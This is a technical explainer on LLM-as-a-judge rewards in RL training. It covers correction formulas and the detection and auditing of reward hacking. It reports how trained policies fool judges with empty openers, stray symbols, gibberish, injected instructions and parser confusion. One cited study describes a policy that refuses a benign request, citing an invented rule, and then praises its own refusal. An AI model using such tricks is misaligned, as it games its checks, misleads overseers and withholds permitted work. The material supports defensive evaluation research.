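true pass rate = (observed pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

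Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good responses and 20% of bad ones. If 500 of 1,000 responses are good, it accepts 450 of those and 100 of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate is 0.55. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.55 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5.

In practice, the error rates must also be estimated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends doing this from human-labelled responses and reporting a confidence interval for the corrected rate. With 100 responses labelled good and 100 labelled bad, the corrected rate in the example has a standard error of about 0.036, even if the judge has scored millions of others. If those 200 responses are a random sample of the ones under evaluation, their human labels alone give a standard error of 0.035, so the correction doesn't make the estimate more precise. It can still help when the labelled responses aren't a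 random sample.

The correction is also unstable for weak judges. Its variance grows with 1/(TPR − FPR)², so reducing the difference from 0.7 to 0.2 makes the variance about twelve times as large, other things being equal.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines how correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can reverse their ranking. Suppose the second model is worse, with a true pass rate of 0.45, but writes so persuasively that the judge accepts 35% of its bad responses. Its observed pass rate is about 0.60. Correcting this with the first model's FPR of 0.2 gives 0.57, so the second model seems better than the first, whose rate is 0.50.

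The formula corrects an average but doesn't identify which responses the judge got wrong. Applying it to individual rewards wouldn't change GRPO training, because it only shifts and rescales them.

### Constrained likelihood

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of responses labelled by both humans and the judge with a large set labelled only by the judge. The method jointly estimates the failure rate θ, the share of failures that the judge flags (the true positive rate, TPR), and the share of sound responses that it flags by mistake (the false positive rate, FPR).

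Each observation has a probability that depends on the three unknown rates:

| Observation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Human finds a failure, judge flags it | θ × TPR |
| Human finds a failure, judge misses it | θ × (1 − TPR) |
| Human finds no failure, judge flags one | (1 − θ) × FPR |
| Human finds no failure, judge agrees | (1 − θ) × (1 − FPR) |
| No human label, judge flags a failure | θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR |
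| No human label, judge flags nothing | 1 minus the previous line |

The software searches for the three rates that make all the observed labels most probable. Estimating the rates this way is by itself a large improvement on the simple correction. In the example with 200 labelled responses, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.025 if the judge-only set is very large, which is half the variance obtained from the human labels alone.

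Shen and colleagues then constrain the error rates to ranges calculated from the labelled set, by default 75% credible intervals. If the judge flagged 18 of 20 failures and 16 of 80 sound responses, TPR must lie between about 0.78 and 0.94, and FPR between about 0.16 and 0.26. This keeps the estimated error rates plausible when there are few labels.

The constraints add some bias, because each 75% interval should miss the true rate about a quarter of the time. They still lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the other unstratified methods on data about toxic comments and unsafe responses. Making separate estimates for different levels of judge confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest baseline. If most of the error comes from having few labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more human labels. Both gains were largest when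 labels were scarce. The method handles only pass/fail verdicts, so a developer has to convert a 1–10 score to pass/fail first.

### When the policy's responses change

Both methods assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on labelled and unlabelled responses. Training breaks this assumption, because the policy's responses no longer resemble those with human labels.

Suppose half of the policy's responses are still good after some training, but the bad ones have become more convincing and the judge now accepts 50% of them instead of 20%. The observed pass rate rises from 0.55 to 0.70. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 0.71, so the policy seems to have improved by 21 percentage points when it hasn't improved at all. Constraints based on the old labels would make the problem worse by ruling out the judge's new error rate. The developer can detect the change only by labelling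 a sample of the policy's current responses and measuring the error rates again.

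## How a model in training exploits the judge

Training moves a policy's responses away from the labelled ones and towards whatever the judge overrates. A rare error by the judge hardly changes its result on a fixed test set of responses collected beforehand. But training repeatedly samples many responses and makes the ones with the highest rewards more likely, so if the policy can produce a response that gets more reward than it deserves, training tends to find it.

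Suppose one response in 1,000 consists only of a stock phrase, and the judge wrongly gives that phrase full marks. On a test set of 1,000 responses, this error lowers the judge's accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. In a GRPO group of eight where the other seven responses get 0, the phrase gets an advantage of 2.47, the highest possible. If each update then multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.05, it makes up 3% of responses after 70 updates, about half after 140, and 95% after 200, by which point the unchanged judge scores almost every response wrongly.

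### Three targets

A policy can gain undeserved reward at three points in the pipeline:

| Target | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's preferences | The judge overrates a feature that has nothing to do with quality | A response praises its own thoroughness |
| The judge's willingness to accept empty or irrelevant answers | The judge passes a response that doesn't attempt the task | The whole response is "Solution" |
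| The parser | The judge's assessment is sound, but the code records a different score | The code reads a number that the judge quoted from the response |

The policy receives only the final number, so training can push it towards any of the three. The difference matters to the developer because a better judge won't fix a faulty parser, and a judge with balanced preferences may still accept an empty response.

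### Empty answers that judges accept

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) begins with a training run that collapsed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The judge received the question, the response and the correct answer, and replied YES or NO, for a reward of 1 or 0. During training on 30,000 questions, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

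The researchers then gave the policy 5,000 other questions. Its entire response was "Thought Process:" for 94.26% of them and "Let's solve this problem step by step." for another 3.00%. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses as correct. A policy can easily discover such phrases because many ordinary solutions begin with them and it only has to stop early.

Zhao and colleagues tested ten trivial responses on five sets of mathematics and general questions to find out how common the weakness was. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were openers such as "Thought process:" and "Solution", including the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None contained an answer, so every YES from a judge was a false positive.

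The table compares the judges' false-positive rates with their accuracy on VerifyBench, an ordinary test of whether a judge can match answers to a reference. The highest rate is for one trivial response on one set of questions. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | VerifyBench accuracy | Average FPR | Highest FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95.7 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
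| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| General-Verifier | 67.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 94.5 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on VerifyBench, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts more than four times as many trivial responses. An average across question types can also hide a serious weakness. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted only 0.7% of trivial responses on one set of general questions, but 28.2% on competition mathematics. Parsing errors don't explain these results, because in a separate test on ordinary responses, nearly every judge gave a readable verdict every time.

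The larger Qwen judges were also worse than the medium-sized ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a capable judge sometimes solves the problem itself, finds that its solution matches the reference, and says YES without properly checking the response. Removing the question from the prompt makes it harder for the judge to solve the problem, and doing so cut Qwen2.5-72B's average FPR on school mathematics from 87.6% to 0%. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the FPR fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this shortcut can't be the whole explanation.

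Combining step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote over five judgements didn't reliably help. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall average from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Voting removes random errors, but judges usually accept "Solution" systematically.

A list of forbidden phrases wouldn't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to the phrases they had tested. One match, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on 50.0% of the school mathematics questions.

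They then retrained the judge. They took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it NO. They added these examples to 160,000 ordinary judgements and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. None of the ten test phrases was in the new examples, but the retrained judge, Master-RM-7B, rejected almost all of them. It still agreed closely with human labels, with a kappa of 0.90.

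Most of the improvement may have come from the ordinary judgements. An earlier judge, also based on Qwen2.5-7B but trained only on the original 160,000, already had an average FPR of 1.1%. The truncated solutions helped most in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. These tests use fixed responses, and a policy that trains against the new judge may find a weakness the tests didn't cover. The judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates aren't estimates for current models.

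### When a more accurate judge is easier to exploit

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of verifier, its term for anything that checks a response against a known answer. A rule-based verifier is a program, and a model-based verifier is a judge that is given the known answer.

The programs were almost never wrong when they accepted an answer, but they rejected many correct ones. Depending on the program, they accepted only 78% to 88% of correct answers on one difficult set of mathematics problems, and 35% to 58% on general science. They rejected more correct answers when a stronger model had written them. A policy can hardly exploit such a program, but it also gets no reward for many of its correct answers.

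Huang and colleagues therefore combined the two. The program checked each response first, and a small judge then reviewed only the responses the program rejected. The judge can accept correct answers that the program wrongly rejected, but any error it adds is a false pass.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and compared its best average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. With the program alone, the policy reached 55.0%. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the judge, it reached 57.3%. The researchers then fine-tuned this judge on about 20,000 examples of good judgements, which made it more accurate, but the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge reached only 55.6%.

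After about 450 training steps, the reward surged while the policy's scores from GPT-4o kept falling. GPT-4o served as the gold judge on 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The policy had found two kinds of response that the fine-tuned judge often accepted: a single symbol such as "{", and long strings of meaningless text.

The same thing happened on two other datasets. On general science questions, the gap between the judge's reward and GPT-4o's assessment grew to about 0.2. After training, the policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, slightly below the 36.4% it scored before training.

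Huang and colleagues tested the judges directly with 13 kinds of deceptive answer on 471 problems. The table shows some of the success rates, in percent. It also shows each judge's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that it accepts) on answers that the program had rejected.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Misleading opening | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Injected instructions |
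|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.8 | 5.3 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 16.1 |
| General-Verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 18.1 | 3.6 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Fine-tuning made the first judge more accurate but also easier to fool with most of these tricks. Greater accuracy doesn't itself make a judge easier to fool, since xVerify-3B was even more accurate and almost impossible to fool. When xVerify-3B supplied the reward, the gap between the training reward and GPT-4o's assessment never exceeded 0.004. The original DeepSeek judge accepted nearly a quarter of the empty symbols, but the policy didn't exploit this during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies weren't strong enough to find the weakness, so a judge that one policy doesn't exploit may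 still be exploited by another.

They attribute xVerify's resistance partly to its giving a verdict directly, without first writing reasoning that a deceptive answer could steer. A direct verdict can't be enough by itself, since most of the judges tested by Zhao and colleagues also wrote only YES or NO. The resistant judges in both studies gave a direct verdict and had also been trained on many labelled verdicts.

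The two studies report very different false-positive rates for Qwen2.5-72B. It accepted most of the trivial responses in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but only 0.4% of the empty symbols in Huang and colleagues'. The prompts probably explain much of this difference. Huang and colleagues' usual prompt for untrained judges left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers. A false-positive rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the judge, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured in someone else's pipeline applies to their own.

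### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges

In both of these studies, the judge had a correct answer to compare with. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (March 2026) studied whether a judge that reasons before scoring gives a better reward than one that doesn't when requests are open-ended and have no such answer.

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and these scores served as training data for smaller judges based on Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges were trained in two stages. They first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score, a method known as distillation. In the second stage, they practised judging with GRPO and received this reward:

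reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

The reward was −1 if the score was invalid. Liu and colleagues found that the second stage, GRPO, mainly improved the format of the judgements. After imitation alone, 5% to 10% of judgements had problems such as endless repetition, compared with less than 1% after GRPO.

The trained judges' expected scores then served as the reward for three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training used GRPO with eight responses per prompt and ran for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 prompts that the judges hadn't seen. At intervals, the gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 separate prompts.

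Training with non-reasoning judges led to ordinary reward hacking. Most policies eventually got a 9 from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell. A larger judge delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but the decline still happened even with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and a penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent it either.

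With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Based on those scores alone, the reasoning judges appeared to have solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then inspected 100 responses and found the same strategy throughout. In one example, a user asks for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The Llama policy refuses, citing a supposed platform rule against writing text. It then adds a line that marks the end of the response, a comment that the refusal was correct and well explained, and an invented rule that bans exactly what the user asked for.

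The gold judge gave these responses high scores, even though the researchers had added rules against such tricks to its prompt after a preliminary experiment. They rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still didn't detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for o3. On the benchmark's harder prompts, it scored only 39.1%.

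A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, did even better, with 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. It used false end-of-text markers and praised itself, and it also added requirements to the user's request that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and mark the other response down for ignoring them.

The judges' agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses gave little warning of any of this. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha:

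| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 0.897 | Policies failed to keep high scores |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 0.860 | Policies failed to reach high scores |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled and then GRPO | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled and then GRPO | 0.893 | Kept rising |

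The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but training with it still led to the usual reward hacking. Reward hacking was also more severe with distilled judges that wrote an average of 43 tokens of reasoning than with those that wrote about 200, and those that wrote almost 1,000 gave the best results.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for training a good reasoning judge. Their results also allow a less favourable interpretation. A judge trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning may also pick up its blind spots, so a response that exploits them will score well with both judges. A judge trained without that reasoning has different blind spots, and the gold judge detects when a policy exploits them. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.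 The slow early rise in the gold scores may be real improvement, but the scores are weak evidence for it because the policy later learned to exploit the gold judge.

The high benchmark results didn't extend to the policies based on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, which did much worse on Arena-Hard-V2. Since OpenAI developed both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, the success against GPT-4.1 is weaker evidence about judges from other companies, but it does show that a second judge isn't automatically an independent check. xVerify's direct verdicts resisted manipulation when it had a correct answer to compare with, but the direct scores of the non-reasoning judges in this experiment were easy to exploit on open-ended requests.

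### Which of the judge's errors the policy inherits

A judge can damage a policy even if it rejects nonsense. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used 814 training runs to test which errors a policy carries over to new questions. The policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher average score than "I don't know" only if the grader accepted the answer more than half the time.

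The judges include models from 2026. Five small judges, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, received only the question and the answer and gave a probability that the answer was correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 served as a much stronger judge. For comparison, some policies were trained with the answer key instead of a judge.

Exploiting a judge's errors about individual answers hardly helps a policy on new questions. On training questions, the judge used to train a policy accepted that policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points, because the policy had memorised each wrong answer for its own question.

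The judge's errors about a whole kind of question did affect Llama's answers to other questions of that kind. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of these correctly before training, and at a strict threshold the Qwen3.5-9B judge rejected 11 of the 12. After training, Llama said "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known. It still answered nearly all the questions about present-day capitals.

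The policy still knew most of the answers. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer. The judge also had relevant knowledge. It put the probability that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic at 0.96, but this fell short of the threshold, which was above 0.98.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts at the same strictness and changed only the 12 verdicts on former-state capitals. Llama refused 31% of new questions about such capitals when none of the 12 verdicts was a rejection, 85% when four were, and 97% when all 12 were.

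The rewards explain why four rejections had such a large effect. If the judge also rejects the five wrong answers, it accepts 8 of the 17 answers about former states. Answering then earns an average reward of 0.47, slightly less than the 0.5 for "I don't know". If the judge accepted all 12 correct answers, answering would earn 0.71. With the four rejections, a policy that treats these questions as one group gets more reward by refusing them all, including those where the judge would have accepted the answer. Llama refused 62% to 95% of the questions about former-state capitals where its own judge accepted the answer.

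The threshold decides how much of this happens. These are the results for Llama with the Qwen3.5-9B judge. True reward is the reward on new questions, recalculated with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Threshold | True reward | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| Default, probability of at least 0.5 | 81.7 | 0% |
| Accepts as many answers as the answer key | 81–82 | 42% |
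| Accepts 50% of answers | 74.3 | 88% |
| Accepts 35% of answers | 69.0 | 98% |

The default threshold is too lenient, even though it looks best in this table. The judge accepted many wrong answers, so the policy never learned to answer "I don't know". Training raised its true reward by only one point, and it gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 for the policy trained with the answer key.

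A careful developer might choose the second threshold, because it cut wrong answers to a third of the number at the default threshold with almost the same true reward. But a developer who checked only overall accuracy and the share of refusals would not have seen that the policy had stopped answering 42% of the questions in a category it knew.

The effect also depends on the judge. With Gemma-4-12B as the judge, Llama lost only 3% of the former-state capitals at this second threshold, but 91% at the strictest one. Llama lost none with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its default threshold. A panel of judges gave no protection, because the small judges were uncertain about similar answers. With a majority vote of five at the strictest threshold, one policy lost 85% of the category and the other 95%.

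Strong judges have an advantage here because they don't wrongly doubt the category, but the policy learned very little from their knowledge of individual answers. On new questions, training with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or the answer key corrected only about one more answer per 100 than training without outside knowledge.

The form of an answer also carries over to new questions. In all eight runs with a grader that favoured long answers, the policy answered new questions at greater length. This helps explain why an opener such as "Thought process:" can spread through a whole training run, since it works whatever the question is.

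These results come from short factual questions, policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and training runs of 120 steps. The same effect would be harder to notice with essays, because there is no answer key to show which categories the judge undervalues.

### Extraction rules and the parser

Code that extracts an answer can also be accurate on ordinary responses and still make a poor reward. A forum post describes a small open experiment that shows how this can happen. The experiment concerns the policy's answers rather than a judge's verdicts, and each setting ran only once, so it is much weaker evidence than the studies above.

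The policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on 100 school mathematics problems. The prompt asked it to put its final answer between two tags. In one run, the reward depended only on the tags, and the share of correctly formatted responses rose from 0.438 to 1.000 while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. When the reward was 70% accuracy and 30% format, both accuracy and formatting improved.

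The experiment also compared three extraction rules. The last-number rule took the last number in the response, the lenient rule accepted a response if the correct number appeared anywhere in it, and the strict rule read only the number between the tags. The table's second column gives each rule's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for identifying the policy's actual final answer in 500 responses. The other columns show accuracy after training with each rule as the reward. To measure that accuracy, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the final answers under greedy decoding, and the last-number rule identified them under sampling.

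| Rule used as the reward | F1 before training | Accuracy, greedy decoding | Accuracy, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number | 0.938 | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Correct number anywhere | 0.813 | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Number between the tags | 0.473 | 0.480 | 0.282 |
| No training | – | 0.460 | 0.265 |

With greedy decoding, the most accurate extraction rule produced the worst policy. But that test had only 50 questions, so the difference between accuracies of 0.320 and 0.460 is only seven answers and may be chance. With sampling, the order changed, and all three policies did better than the untrained one. The experiment doesn't show that an accurate extraction rule is a bad reward. The collapse under the format-only reward is more convincing because accuracy fell by almost 90%.

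A parser can also mistake a score that the judge quotes from the response for the judge's own score, as in the parser tests described earlier. When this raises the reward, training makes responses more likely to contain text that looks like a verdict, even if the judge recognised the response as poor. The risk is probably greater when training prompts ask the policy to grade or review something, because its ordinary responses then contain scores.

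There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a policy learning to do this in training. The closest is the policy in Liu and colleagues' experiment that wrote a false end to its response and then assessed itself. Those additions misled the judges into giving high scores themselves, and there is no sign that the parser misread those scores.

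## Checking a judge before training and watching it during training

A judge's false positive rate (FPR) on a trick matters only if the policy produces that trick. Before training, a developer can measure the FPR and check whether the policy produces the trick. Together, these results predict reasonably well which weakness the policy will exploit first.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two rates into a number they call exposure:

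exposure = N × propensity × FPR

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded tricks per training step. It equals N × propensity × FPR, where N is the number of responses per step and propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of the trick. With 256 responses per step, a trick that makes up 2% of responses and has an FPR of 60% has an exposure of 3.1. A trick that occurs once in 10,000 responses and has an FPR of 95% has an exposure of 0.02.

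To test the forecast, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They used 14 patterns, such as "{", "Thought process:" and unsupported claims that the answer is correct, and measured each one's FPR on 471 problems. The policy produced these patterns by itself only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers planted them by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples, and its share changed between seeds while its FPR stayed the same.

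The 36 main GRPO runs lasted 300 steps each. Four judges supplied the reward in 24 runs, half on hard prompts and half on easy ones. Three further judges supplied it in nine runs on hard prompts, and the last three runs were controls without planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted responses rose by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs:

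| Forecast based on | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| FPR alone | 6 of 12 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 |

In five of these runs, the first pattern to be exploited had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity. FPR is still useful for finding patterns that are likely to be exploited. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, an exploited pattern had a higher FPR than an unexploited one in 93.7% of comparisons, and a higher exposure in 97.4%. But FPR is much worse at predicting which pattern will be exploited first.

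Lyu and colleagues also used exposure to forecast which pattern the policy would exploit first in ten further runs, recording each forecast before the run began. In six runs, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and the forecast was right every time. In the other four, a rule rejected one pattern throughout training, and the forecast was right three times. Blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps, because the policy switched to another pattern.

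Exposure also helps to explain why the fine-tuned judge in the previous section was easier to exploit than the original, even though it was more accurate. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. With the same starting policies and hard prompts, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

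### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

All 12 cases occurred on hard prompts, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy prompts, which it solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 didn't spread.

With pass/fail rewards, if the judge accepts only one response in a group of eight, that response has an advantage of 2.47, as in the previous section. If it accepts six, each has an advantage of only 0.54. A trick that fools the judge can therefore have a larger advantage on a hard prompt, where it may be the only accepted response, than on an easy one, where the judge also accepts several correct answers. Using average acceptance rates from early in training, Lyu and colleagues estimate that an accepted trick had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones.

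Copies of a trick that the judge rejects get negative advantages, so training reinforces the trick on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the other responses in its group. The judges that the policy could exploit accepted about 20% of all responses on hard prompts and 61% to 67% on easy ones. A trick with an FPR of 60% would therefore be accepted far more often than average on hard prompts but slightly less often than average on easy ones, where training would make it rarer.

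The experiment used only one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, one kind of mathematics problem and 14 known patterns. The hard and easy prompts came from different mixes of sources. In the main runs, planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the controls without planted patterns showed no exploitation. The results support using exposure to rank known weaknesses, but they don't show how often an ordinary policy would exploit one.

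Exposure also predicts only which pattern is exploited first. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the second pattern later replaced the first. In all three, the second pattern had a higher FPR, which became the deciding factor once the first pattern made up most of each group.

### Carrying out the audit

The audit needs no training run:

1. List the patterns to test, including empty responses, common openers and anything that earlier runs exploited.
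2. Insert each into the real judge prompt for several hundred questions and count how often the judge accepts it.
3. Sample the starting policy on the training prompts and count how often each pattern occurs.
4. Multiply the two rates by the number of responses per step.

Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 responses from each starting policy for each difficulty level, about 5% as many as one training run produces. If a pattern never occurs in such a sample, its exposure is at most 0.19 with 95% confidence. This calculation only covers patterns that someone thought to list, so it is also worth having a gold judge check the sampled responses that the training judge accepts, then reading the ones the gold judge rejects.

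A generated rubric needs its own check, because a judge that applies a bad rubric faithfully still gives a bad reward. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests generated rubrics with questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One model writes the rubric, and a second reads it and writes a response designed to score highly. A judge compares this response with an honest one, and a third model checks the second model's response against a list of prohibited claims. A rubric fails if a response with unsupported claims scores at least as high as the honest one.

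In one example, the task was to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence didn't provide one. The generated rubric awarded points for "0.0%". A response that stated this figure scored 100 out of 100, while one that explained why no probability could be given scored 36.

Rubrics from eleven models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. These rates depend heavily on the final check. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, responses and scores the same and changed only the checking model's configuration, the failure rate was 33%, 76% or 67%. A developer can use the method to choose between two rubrics under the same check, but the failure rate means little without the details of that check. The test is also harsher than ordinary training in that the attacking model could read the rubric.

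### How quickly a policy finds a bias

An audit before training covers only the starting policy, which training then changes. Wang, Hao and colleagues built CHERRL to study when reward hacking begins, and used it for the eight runs with a planted bias described in the introduction. One judge gives a score without the planted bias. A second adds 0.5 if it finds a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy is trained on the sum, but the researchers can see both parts. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3.5-27B was used for both judges.

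They dated the onset of hacking to the step at which the average bonus had reached a threshold and the feature was common among the highest-scoring responses. Since any threshold is partly arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the most frequent result. Here are the six runs with hacking, on an instruction-following dataset (VerInstruct) and a medical one (HealthBench):

| Planted bias and dataset | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Agent's estimate (step) |
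|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring phrases, HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 | 75 |
| Specific words, HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 | 86 |
| Specific words, VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 | 132 |
| Three-part format, VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 | 383 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 | 454 |
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 | 482 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. Self-praise had an odds ratio of 0.53, so the odds of finding it in a good response were about half those in a poor one. Policies generally found a bias sooner when its feature already appeared in good responses, probably because training reinforced the two together. This pattern rests on only six runs, and the odds ratio, unlike exposure, doesn't account for how common the feature is. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature's rarity explains the two runs without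 hacking.

After the onset, most features spread quickly, but the three-part format was slower. Qwen3-4B produced that format in only 66% of attempts when directly asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Its share of high-scoring responses took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

The damage wasn't always visible on other benchmarks. After training on HealthBench with the self-praise bias, the policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without it and 42.8 before training. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares responses, the policy trained on VerInstruct scored higher with the bias (10.5) than without it (8.5).

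### Dating the onset from the logs

The last column of the table comes from an agent that reads training logs. It is given the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, measures that change with its own code, and narrows down the step where it began.

With Qwen3.5-plus as its model, the agent's estimate of when hacking began was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the three-part format, whose onset was hard to define because it ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds. A general coding agent with the same model was off by an average of 33 steps. A simpler monitor read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

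These results show that ordinary logs can contain enough information to identify when reward hacking began without a gold judge. However, the agent read each log after the run had ended, so it could compare the onset with what came later. All six runs also contained hacking, so they can't be used to estimate how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent is better suited to choosing which checkpoint to return to than to stopping a run automatically.

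### What to log

| What to log | How to record it | What a change can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judgements | Complete text, with the prompt, response, score and training step | A new trick, or a parser that reads the wrong number |
| Parse-failure rate | Share of judgements, separated by cause | A fault in the judge, or responses that break its output |
| Score distribution | Share of responses at each score, and the uniform-group rate | Nearly every response gets the top score, so the judge no longer separates them |
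| Response length | Median, and the shares that are almost empty or reach the token limit | Collapse to a stock phrase, or padding |
| Gap to a gold judge | Both judges' scores for the same new responses | The policy pleases the training judge without improving |

It also helps to split the last four by task and language.

The gap between the training judge's score and a gold judge's score is the most direct warning, but also the most expensive. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, also graded the policy's responses to a separate benchmark. The gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to as much as 44 points. On science questions, the gold judge's score fell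 by about 22 points from its peak.

Growth in the gap matters more than its size, because a gold judge that is always stricter produces a constant gap. Yang and colleagues also recorded how often the training judge accepted a criterion that the gold judge rejected, which shows where the policy gets undeserved credit. Late in training on science questions, every response from the ordinary policy reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Response length alone would have been a useful warning in this case.

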